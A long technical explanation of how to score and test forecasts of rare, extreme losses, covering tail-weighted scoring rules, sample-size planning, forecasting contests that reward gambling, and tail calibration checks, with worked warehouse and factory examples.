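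Holzmann and Klar point out that quantile weighting emphasizes a region that depends on the forecast. The top 5% of a cautious forecast may start at a loss of 100, and the top 5% of a careless one at 5. The score is still proper, but it doesn't show who is better at forecasting losses above 10. Thresholds are better when a particular amount matters, and quantiles are better when each case has its own scale.

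Putting all the weight on one level, such as 99%, would be a mistake. The score would then depend only on the estimate of what banks call value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed 1% of the time, and not on estimates of how much larger losses might be.

### Weighted versions of the log score

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed two scores that focus the log score on a region. Let $f$ be the forecast density, let $w(y)$ be 1 for losses above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let $P=\int w(z)f(z)\,dz$ be the forecast probability of passing the threshold. The conditional likelihood score is

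$$\text{CL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{P},$$

and the censored likelihood score is

$$\text{CSL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-\big(1-w(y)\big)\log(1-P).$$

The conditional score is the log score with the forecast reweighted, as described earlier, so it grades the predicted size of large losses but not their predicted probability. The censored score also grades that probability, because it treats everything below the threshold as a single outcome, "no large loss", with probability $1-P$.

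These are the expected scores for the warehouse, with probabilities in place of densities and a fourth forecaster who always says 50%:

| Forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1%) | 0.891 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Never (0%) | 0.900 | undefined | infinite |
| Always (100%) | 89.1 | 0 | infinite |

An accident at the warehouse can have only one size, so every forecaster who gives an accident a probability above zero gets a perfect conditional score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) also separates whether large values occur from how large they are, and shows that a forecast can get either one right while getting the other wrong.

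The remedy from Holzmann and Klar, a separate yes-or-no score for passing the threshold, also works with scores other than the logarithm. Take any proper score $S$ for the distribution and any strictly proper score $s$ for a yes-or-no event, and let $f_w=wf/P$ be the forecast distribution of losses above the threshold. The combined score is

$$w(y)\,\big[S(f_w,y)+s(P,1)\big]+\big(1-w(y)\big)\,s(P,0).$$

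The forecaster is always graded on the probability $P$ it gave that the loss would pass the threshold, and is also graded on the predicted size if the loss does pass it. If the log score is used for both, $P$ cancels when a large loss occurs, and the result is the censored likelihood score. The evaluator can also combine the CRPS for the size with a Brier score for the probability, but has to decide how much each should count, because the CRPS is in dollars and the Brier score has no units.

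de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid that decision by merging all the unimportant outcomes into one and then applying the original score. They illustrate the need for this with a vase of six balls: one silver, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He guesses that there are one silver, four orange and one blue, and his friend Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam has the better expected log score because she is right about the blue balls, although Jim knows his exact chance of winning. Once orange and blue count as a single losing outcome, Jim does better.

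### Near misses and very large losses

The log score looks only at the probability of what happened, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose one forecaster expects the warehouse's accident, with its 1% chance, to cost 90, and another expects it to cost 20. When it costs 100, both have given zero probability to the outcome and both get an infinite censored likelihood score. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds 0.001 to the expected score of the forecaster who said 90 and 0.008 to that of the one who said 20, who does nearly as badly as "never". (With smooth densities the log score would be less harsh, but it would still ignore distance.)

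The threshold-weighted CRPS has a different weakness. It squares errors in probability, so it can nearly ignore a very large loss that is also very rare. Lerch and colleagues describe an alternative that adds up log scores over the thresholds instead of Brier scores:

$$-\int w(z)\,\log\big|F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y>z\}\big|\,dz.$$

The table shows the cost of giving a loss one tenth of its true probability, counting thresholds above 10:

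| True risk | Expected loss understated by | Added to the threshold-weighted CRPS | Added to the logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 100 | 0.9 | 0.0073 | 1.27 |
| 0.01% chance of 100,000 | 9 | 0.0008 | 14.0 |

The error on the larger loss matters ten times as much to an insurer, but it adds only about a ninth as much to the threshold-weighted CRPS. In the logarithmic version, it adds 11 times as much. This supports part of Taleb's complaint, since a forecaster can have an almost perfect threshold-weighted CRPS and still be badly wrong about the expected loss. It also supports Tetlock and colleagues, who suggest logarithmic scoring for extreme risks. However, logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to any forecast that rules out a loss that then happens.

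If a loss has an infinite mean, even a forecast that matches its true distribution has an infinite expected CRPS. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite evidence that the tail of pandemic deaths is heavy enough to make the theoretical mean infinite. Putting equal weight on all thresholds above some point doesn't fix this, but a weight of $1/z$ at threshold $z$ does for any Pareto tail. This weighting is the same as scoring the logarithm of the loss, so the thresholds from 10 to 100 count as much as those from 1,000 to 10,000. The drawback is that one more death counts for less in a large pandemic than in a small one.

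### Point forecasts

Many organizations still ask for a single number, such as tomorrow's expected rainfall. Consistency is the counterpart of propriety for such forecasts. A scoring formula is consistent for the mean if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean, but it can stop being so when the evaluator selects which cases to score.

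Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether its expensive System B beats its automated System A in heavy rain. B's developers see A's forecast before they issue their own. Scoring only the hours with at least 20 mm of rain would reward them for exaggerating, as choosing cases by outcome usually does. If the agency scores the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can forecast 20 mm to include an hour whenever they expect that forecast to beat A's. If it scores only the hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can't influence the selection, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

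Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to emphasize extremes in point forecasts. Taggart's solution is to keep every case and split the squared error into a part for values below a threshold $a$ and a part for values above it. Each part is consistent for the mean. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the upper part is

$$S_2(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & x<a,\ y<a\\ (y-a)^2 & x<a,\ y\ge a\\ (x-y)^2 & x\ge a,\ y\ge a\\ (x-a)^2+2(x-a)(a-y) & x\ge a,\ y<a.\end{cases}$$

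Squared error can be split at a threshold $a$. The part above $a$ measures the regret of users who act when the forecast exceeds some level, averaged over all levels above $a$. In Taggart's synthetic data, two systems had nearly the same mean squared error, but splitting it at 10 showed that one was better below 10 and the other above.

The method works much less well for rare disasters. The honest point forecast for the warehouse is its expected loss, 1. With $a=10$, this forecast and "never" both have an expected upper score of 81, because both are below the threshold. "Always" scores 9,801, which is much worse. The score therefore penalizes always predicting the disaster, but it is the same for someone who knows about the risk and someone who denies it. A point forecast can carry information about the tail only if it sometimes reaches the tail, so forecasts of rare losses need to be distributions.

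### Choosing the threshold

The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing any outcomes, at a level that matters to the people who will use the forecasts. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), a guide to forecasting software, suggests basing the weights on the losses each outcome would cause or on official warning levels. An insurer's threshold could be the loss that would exhaust its reserves, and a town's could be the river level that would overflow the embankment. The threshold can differ from case to case as long as it depends only on facts known beforehand.

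If the threshold is set from the test results, for example by counting only the top 5% of observed losses, the outcomes influence the weights again. It is safer to base it on a percentile of the losses in earlier records.

A threshold can be too high to be useful; at 200, all three warehouse forecasters would score exactly zero. Evaluators who are unsure where the important losses begin can raise the weight gradually instead of switching it on at one point. Lerch and colleagues do this with a weight that follows the cumulative distribution of a bell curve centered on 1.64. In their simulation, the perfect forecaster then scores 0.053 and the one who knows only the long-run distribution scores 0.062. This gap is wider than under the sharp cutoff, partly because more of the ordinary values count.

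### Adding an unweighted score

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting helps much. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the ordinary log score in theory gives close to the most powerful test for finding it. When both forecasts were wrong, their simulations showed no systematic gain from weighting either. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting is meant instead to find a forecast that is good in the important region even if it is poor elsewhere. They note that the competing forecasts in the simulations never differed in that way.

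Real forecasters often do. Suppose the warehouse also has routine losses, so that in a year without an accident it loses either 0 or 8, equally often. An accident specialist gives the accident its correct 1% chance but can't predict the routine losses. A routine specialist always knows which routine loss to expect but says an accident is impossible. Their expected scores are:

| Forecaster | Thresholds up to 10 | Thresholds above 10 | Ordinary CRPS |
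|---|---|---|---|
| Accident specialist | 2.02 | 0.891 | 2.91 |
| Routine specialist | 0.06 | 0.900 | 0.96 |

The routine specialist scores much better on the ordinary CRPS, and more data would not change that. A company that wants to know whether an accident could ruin it needs the weighted score.

But if that score were the only one, the accident specialist would have no reason to forecast routine losses carefully. Someone who gave a 1% chance of an accident and otherwise predicted a loss of 8 every year would still score 0.891. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because below the threshold it depends only on the total probability.

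Giving the lower thresholds a small positive weight makes the score strictly proper again, but here the routine specialist takes the lead once thresholds up to 10 get more than about 0.5% of the weight of those above. Reporting the weighted and unweighted scores separately is therefore better. An evaluator could set a minimum standard for the unweighted CRPS in advance and rank the systems that meet it by the weighted score. An honest distribution gives the best expected value of both, so forecasters wouldn't have to worsen one score to improve the other.

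## How many cases an evaluation needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many years of records are needed to show that the honest 1% forecast for the warehouse beats a forecast of "never".

### Planning the test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for language model tests that works for most average scores. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between two systems' scores and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The number of independent cases required is

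$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}\approx 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, "never" scores better than the honest forecaster by 0.009 in a year without an accident and worse by 1.791 in a year with one. The honest forecaster is therefore ahead by 0.009 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the test needs roughly 3,100 cases, of which about 31 will be accidents.

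The number of accidents needed, about 31, hardly depends on how rare the accident is. A 1-in-1,000 risk therefore takes about 31,000 cases, and a one-in-a-million risk takes about 31 million. The size of the loss makes no difference, because it multiplies $\delta$ and $s$ equally. Subtler errors take more cases to detect. Telling an honest 1% from a forecast of 0.5% requires about 12,400. Tests on everyday questions can be much smaller. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that about 350 settled questions are enough to detect an AI forecaster whose Brier score beats a prediction market's by 0.02, and that an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many.

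A test that is too small can pick the wrong winner. The honest forecaster beats "never" only if accidents happen in more than 0.5% of the cases. In 100 cases there is a 37% chance of no accident, and then "never" wins. In 500 cases "never" still wins 12% of the time. If no accident happens, "never" leads by exactly 0.009 in every case. Because the difference doesn't vary, the win would look certain in a standard significance test. Before the test, evaluators should therefore estimate $s$ from plausible probabilities and decide how many accidents they need to see to name a winner.

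Asking a model the same question several times has limited benefit because it averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But each case still has only one outcome, such as a dam failing or holding, and more answers don't reduce the randomness in that outcome.

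### When nothing has gone wrong

If a system has run $n$ times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. This "rule of three" holds because a system with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence level, a thousand trials without a failure rule out rates above about 0.3%.

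According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, since a trial that couldn't have detected one will also report none.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) gave robot skills an exam of 100 episodes and failed any skill that had even one safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time would still pass 37% of the time. An exam with no aborts showed only that the rate was below 3.6%. (This is higher than the rule of three gives because the paper used a two-sided interval.) Two skills each had one abort in the exam, but on 300 new layouts, one almost never aborted and the other aborted about 1% of the time.

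*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety testing. For any fixed definition of harm and capped number of roughly independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding none is uninformative, however varied the prompts. If a model does harm once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 trials will find nothing 99% of the time. A stricter definition that also counts borderline responses raises the rate and can make it high enough to detect, but the test then measures something milder.

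### Weighted and correlated cases

Stake weights reduce the amount of information in a test, because a few cases come to dominate the average. If scores vary about equally from case to case, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

cases, which is called the effective sample size. Among 1,000 cases, suppose ten have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. The effective sample size is then about 12. Even that is generous if the ten cases concern rare disasters. With a 1% chance of disaster in each, there is a 90% chance that all ten pass without one.

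Correlation between cases has a similar effect. If one earthquake can damage a hundred warehouses, those hundred cases count as far fewer than a hundred independent tests. When $n$ cases fall into groups of $m$, and score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,100 warehouse cases are equivalent to fewer than 300 independent ones.

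Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error, the usual measure of an average's uncertainty, 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test therefore gives about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An evaluator who used those figures to plan a test would need roughly three to six times as many cases as calculated.

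### Averages of heavy-tailed losses

Suppose that in each case, an AI system's mistakes have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1% chance of 100, a 0.1% chance of 1,000 and a 0.01% chance of 10,000. Each adds 1 to the expected loss, which is 4. In a test of 100 cases, there is a 90% chance that neither of the two largest losses occurs. The average loss then tends to be around 2, half the true value. In the other 10% of tests it is at least 10. Most evaluators would therefore see a reassuringly low average, with a standard error about ten times too small, because their data lack the losses that cause most of the variation.

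The sample-size formula assumes that $s$ is finite, but for some heavy-tailed distributions it isn't. For example, a Pareto distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land has a finite average but an infinite standard deviation. Halving the typical error of a sample average then takes about 150 times as many cases, instead of the usual four times as many.

### Do weighted scores detect the better forecast sooner?

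A weighted score ignores or plays down many of the outcomes, so it may need more cases to reach a verdict. Lerch and colleagues argue this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests. Suppose one of two forecast distributions, $f_0$ or $f_1$, is exactly right. The lemma proves that, for any accepted risk of a false positive, the most powerful test picks $f_1$ when

$$\sum_i \log f_1(y_i)-\sum_i \log f_0(y_i)$$

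is large enough. This is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores, with every outcome included.

In the warehouse, a single accident refutes a forecast of "never" under the log score, and 160 cases give an 80% chance of at least one accident. The threshold-weighted CRPS needs 3,100 cases. Against a forecast of 0.5%, the log score has a smaller advantage, needing about 10,000 cases compared with 12,400.

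In their first set of simulations, Lerch and colleagues drew outcomes from a bell curve and compared two forecasts, the curve itself and a heavier-tailed distribution with the same variance. They chose sample sizes that would put about five outcomes beyond each threshold, which takes about 220 outcomes for a threshold two standard deviations below the mean and about 3,700 for a threshold three below. Weighted scores were more powerful at extreme thresholds only because the samples were larger. On the same outcomes, the unweighted log score was competitive with them, and in one-sided tests at extreme thresholds it was much more powerful.

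The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so a second set of comparisons used pairs of wrong forecasts and 100 outcomes. One forecast was always an equal mixture of the true distribution and the other forecast, which made it the better of the two. When the true distribution was a bell curve and the other forecast had a heavy upper tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the true distribution had the heavy tail and the other forecast was the bell curve, raising the threshold made both scores favor the bell curve more often, and the rate at which they favored the mixture fell toward zero. If no outcome passes the threshold, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put above it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. For the same reason, a forecaster who says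 accidents never happen outscores an honest one in a test without accidents.

Holzmann and Klar prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test of which forecast is better in the important region, among all scores that evaluate forecasts only in that region.

Their simulations draw outcomes from a bell curve. In one, the first forecast has too heavy a lower tail and the second too heavy an upper tail. The two are equally bad under unweighted scores, which favor the first only about 2.5% of the time, as expected by chance. Under scores weighted toward high values, the first does better because it is more accurate there. In another simulation, one forecast is wrong only for low values and the other is perfect. The perfect forecast often gets the better unweighted log score, although the two are identical for someone who cares only about high values.

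Holzmann and Klar are right that evaluators can't answer the narrower question with an unweighted score, however much data they have. But in all their simulations the better forecast for high values also has the lighter upper tail, so it benefits from the bias that Lerch and colleagues found. (In one version Holzmann and Klar kept about ten outcomes in the region, so the bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain.) Their test on Deutsche Bank's share price is more convincing. Over 1,525 days, unweighted scores showed no clear difference between a symmetric and a skewed model, but the censored likelihood score showed that the skewed model was significantly better on days when the shares lost at least 1%. However, such losses occurred on 30% of the days, which gave them more than 450 cases, and evaluators of disaster forecasts rarely have that many.

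A weighted score is worth using when the systems may be good at different things and the test will include a few dozen outcomes beyond the threshold. With only a handful of such outcomes, the system that scores best may just be the one that predicted fewer disasters.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to give both systems the same cases and analyze the difference on each one. If the honest forecaster and "never" faced separate warehouses, chance differences in how many accidents each one got would hide the difference between the forecasters, and each would need about 15 million cases instead of 3,100. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that this analysis can detect when one forecaster is always 1% closer to the outcome, a difference that separate error bars would probably miss.

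Pairing also helps with heavy tails. When a loss is larger than either forecaster thought possible, each extra dollar adds the same amount to both CRPS values and cancels out of their difference. That difference cannot exceed twice the area between the two forecast curves $F(z)$, however large the loss.

Evaluators can also select more high-stakes cases. Suppose the 1,000 cases above were a random sample from a pool of 100,000 that included 1,000 high-stakes cases. If the evaluator selects cases in proportion to their stakes, the test will have about 910 high-stakes cases and 90 ordinary ones. Dividing each case's stake weight by its chance of selection corrects for the oversampling. Every case then has a final weight of about 1,100, and the effective sample size rises from 12 to about 1,000. However, the evaluator has to know the stakes of every case in the pool, and 90 ordinary cases provide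 little information about ordinary performance.

Pooling related events is often the only way to collect enough disasters. One dam will never provide 31 failures, but thousands of dams over several decades might. The pooled result is an average, so a system that does well on earth dams and badly on concrete ones may look adequate on both. Dams that fail in the same flood also provide little more evidence than a single failure.

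A simulator can produce as many floods as the evaluator wants. If it also supplies the true probabilities, the evaluator can score forecasts directly against them, so luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the score. Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare language model outputs came close to this by using billions of runs. But for floods, the result holds only for the simulated world, and a simulator's designers have the least data about the floods that matter most.

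The last option is to cap the weights. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 100 in the earlier example raises the effective sample size from 12 to 39. The score remains proper as long as the cap doesn't depend on the outcomes. But the ten high-stakes cases now have half the total weight instead of 91%, so the score is more precise but further from what the evaluator wanted to measure.

### Contests that reward gambling

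Even a proper score can reward dishonesty when forecasters care more about coming first than about their expected score, as many do. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happened. The winner of a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, said he had modeled his rivals' entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

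Adding questions doesn't solve the problem if their answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a language model that is asked in September 2024 to answer political and economic questions about 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler assumes one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly.

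They illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event in a long series has a 2/3 chance; if tails, 1/3. These are the average log scores (lower is better):

| Forecast for every event | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but almost never comes first, because one of the gamblers is always right about the coin.

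When many questions depend on the same rare disaster, a forecaster is most likely to top the leaderboard by ruling it out. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening and would change the answers to most of the questions. A forecaster who ignores it will beat one who reports the 1% chance 99 times in 100, so a company that picks its forecasting system from the top of the leaderboard will probably get one that ignores pandemics.

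This can happen without anyone gambling on purpose. When many models have different biases, the top scorer is likely to be one whose bias happened to fit the test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck had raised the two leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by about 0.9 points. They also found that 13 of the 173 models belonged in a top tier that the test couldn't put in order. Seven of the 13 records set on that leaderboard in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points. This inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about six times as large with an effective sample size of 12.

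Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better proper score gives a better chance of winning. For two forecasters and one event, they show that under mild conditions no other truthful contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often. But with the Brier score, the honest forecaster's chance of beating "never" on one warehouse would be 50.005%. They also propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The honest forecaster would then need about 70 million warehouses to have an 80% chance of winning the prize. This method also guarantees honesty only if the forecasters consider the events independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover the election example.

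Organizers who don't need a single winner can more easily reward each forecaster by score instead of rank. Paleka and colleagues recommend catching lucky gamblers by testing systems on several periods, each with its own forecast date, so that the outcome of any one election is uncertain in only one period. A gambler then has to guess right several times. This works well for elections, but someone who bets against a once-in-a-century pandemic would probably win in every period.

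## Checking the tail of the forecast separately

An insurer may want to know how heavy the tail of its losses is overall, not just above a particular threshold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large values, measures this with the extreme value index. The index is 0 for the light-tailed exponential distribution and $\gamma$ for a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding $z$ is proportional to $z^{-1/\gamma}$. If a Pareto distribution has an index of 0.5, the chance of exceeding a loss falls to a quarter when the loss doubles. If the index is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that an average score can't establish the index.

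### A wrong tail that costs almost nothing

Suppose a factory's yearly losses, in millions, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of a loss above $z$ is $e^{-z}$. One forecaster reports this distribution. Another reports a mixture that puts 99.9% of the weight on the true distribution and 0.1% on a heavy-tailed one, in which the chance of a loss above $z$ is $1/(1+z)^2$.

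| Loss above | True chance | Chance according to the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.98% | 4.98% |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 440,000 |
| 100 | 1 in $10^{43}$ | 1 in 10 million |

The true exponential forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and the mixture's score is worse by only 0.000000026. But the mixture has an extreme value index of 0.5 instead of 0, because its heavy-tailed part accounts for nearly all the probability of very large losses. Reducing that part's weight from 0.1% to 0.0001% makes the difference in CRPS a million times smaller but leaves the index at 0.5. The difference in CRPS is the same if the mixture is true and the forecaster reports the exponential distribution, so ignoring a real heavy tail can worsen the expected score just as little.

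Brehmer and Strokorb show that every proper score has this weakness. Let $g$ be the true distribution, $h$ one with a heavier tail, and $f=\lambda h+(1-\lambda)g$ the mixture. Write $\bar S(a,b)$ for the expected score of reporting $a$ when $b$ is true. Since the score is proper, someone who believes $f$ can't gain by reporting $g$, so $\bar S(f,f)\le\bar S(g,f)$. Outcomes drawn from $f$ come from $h$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $g$ otherwise, which gives

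$$(1-\lambda)\bar S(f,g)+\lambda\bar S(f,h)\le(1-\lambda)\bar S(g,g)+\lambda\bar S(g,h).$$

Propriety also means that $\bar S(f,h)$ is at least $\bar S(h,h)$. Substituting this and rearranging,

$$\bar S(f,g)-\bar S(g,g)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[\bar S(g,h)-\bar S(h,h)\big].$$

If these expected scores are finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, while $f$ keeps the same index as $h$. The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper, so the result also applies to it, however high the threshold.

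Asking forecasters for the index itself doesn't help, because no formula makes the true index the unique best answer. If one did, 0 would have a better expected score than 0.5 when losses follow the exponential distribution, and 0.5 would have the better one when they follow the heavy-tailed distribution. The expected difference between the two scores changes in a straight line as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, so the answers would have to tie for some mixture. But every mixture has an index of 0.5, so a tie would contradict the assumption that the true index is the unique best answer. The variance can't be scored directly either, but it can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the squares, which can. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of such scorable quantities determines the index.

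Using many scores at once is no better than using one. Allen and colleagues consider collections of proper scores that can always distinguish a true distribution from every heavier-tailed one. They prove that in any such collection, the largest penalty for reporting the lighter tail when a heavier one is true is infinite. It is infinite whether the true tail is slightly or much heavier, so the collection can't show which of two wrong tails is closer to the truth.

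### What can still be scored

The result concerns the behavior of the tail beyond every threshold. An evaluator can still score the chance of a loss above 20, the 99.9% quantile, or (together with that quantile) the average loss beyond it. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often want these quantities, and the index is mainly a tool for estimating them.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, add that the same objection applies to the variance. Mixing in a tiny share of a second distribution can also make the variance arbitrarily large, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. If the share is so small that the data probably contain no outcome from the second distribution, no method can detect it without further assumptions.

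That is a good defense of scoring extremes, but an average score can miss a bad tail even when there is enough data to detect it. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, the CRPS would need about 230 million cases to separate the factory's two forecasters. Counting losses above 20 would take far fewer. If none occurred in 1.3 million cases, we could use the rule of three to reject the mixture's probability of 1 in 440,000. It therefore makes sense to check the tail directly as well as score the whole forecast.

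### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking both whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast (occurrence) and whether the outcomes that exceed it are as large as forecast (severity). Forecasts are tail calibrated if both conditions hold as the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome.

The occurrence ratio at a threshold $t$ is the number of cases that exceeded $t$ divided by the sum of the forecast chances of exceeding $t$ over all cases. If the forecast chances of a loss above 10 add up to 50 across 10,000 cases, and 60 such losses happen, the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts understate the risk.

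To check severity, take each case in which the outcome $y$ exceeded $t$ and calculate

$$z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

$z$ is the probability the forecast gave to a loss of $y$ or less, given that the loss would exceed $t$. Suppose $t=10$, a forecast gave a 2% chance of a loss above 10 and a 0.5% chance of one above 25, and the loss was 25. Then $z=0.015/0.02=0.75$. If the forecasts are right about the sizes of losses above $t$, the $z$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 15 of the 60 should be above 0.75. If 30 are, large losses are bigger than forecast, so the forecast tail is too light.

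The diagnostic plot combines the two parts. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, it shows

$$\hat R_t(u)=\frac{\text{number of exceedances with } z\le u}{\text{sum of forecast chances of exceeding } t}.$$

A tail-calibrated forecaster's curve lies close to the diagonal. In the example, the curve is at $30/50=0.6$ when $u=0.75$ and ends at the occurrence ratio, 1.2. If the curve deviates from the diagonal, plotting the two parts separately shows which one causes the deviation. The evaluator then repeats the plot at higher thresholds until too few exceedances remain.

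Both the severity check and the occurrence ratio are necessary. The severity check, like the conditional likelihood score, ignores the forecast probability of passing the threshold. The occurrence ratio compares only totals, so it can miss errors in which cases are rated risky. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who uses the risk level of an unrelated case each time. The total number of exceedances matches the forecasts, but their sizes are far larger than forecast, because big losses come mostly from risky cases that the forecaster didn't recognize.

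The check also can't test the forecast beyond the range of the data. At a threshold of 5, the factory mixture has an expected occurrence ratio of 0.997 and would pass. At a threshold of 20, the ratio is about 0.001, but a million cases would barely be enough to detect the discrepancy.

### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

The usual calibration check for distributions calculates $F(y)$ for every case and tests whether the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold, forecasts that are wrong only about the sizes of those outcomes can shift the resulting curve by at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook.

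Errors can also cancel. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between two forecasts, an even spread from −1 to 1 or an even spread from 0 to 2. Every outcome falls in the upper half of the first forecast's range or the lower half of the second's. Over many tosses, the outcomes' positions within the forecasts are spread evenly, so the forecaster passes the ordinary check. But the two forecasts give an outcome above 0.9 chances of 5% and 55%, an average of 30%, while the true chance is 10%.

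This happens in real forecasts too. Allen and colleagues studied 81,548 day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They tested the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' set of 51 model runs, which gives zero probability to anything above its highest run. They also tested a smoothed version of the runs and two statistical corrections, one using a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other using a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy tail. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, which roughly 3%, 1% and 0.5% of past measurements exceeded.

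Both corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV version's, but its tail was much too light. An evaluator who had only the CRPS and the ordinary calibration plot could easily have chosen the logistic version.

The GEV version did far better on the tail plots, though its statistical tests gave mixed results. These are its p-values, where a low number is evidence against calibration:

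| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At 10 and 15 mm, the other three methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests. Allen and colleagues describe the GEV forecasts as tail calibrated, which is fair relative to the other methods but generous in absolute terms. The tests also treat all cases as independent, but nearby stations often get rain from the same storm, so the p-values are probably too low.

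More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three-day wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 meters per second, roughly the top 2.5%. A simple statistical formula, a neural network and a generative model all failed the tail check. (Adding the check to the training objective improved the tail but made overall calibration worse.)

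### A calibrated tail can be uninformative

Someone who forecasts the same long-run distribution of losses every year can be perfectly tail calibrated without knowing which years are dangerous. Similarly, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is calibrated without knowing which cardinals are more likely to be chosen.

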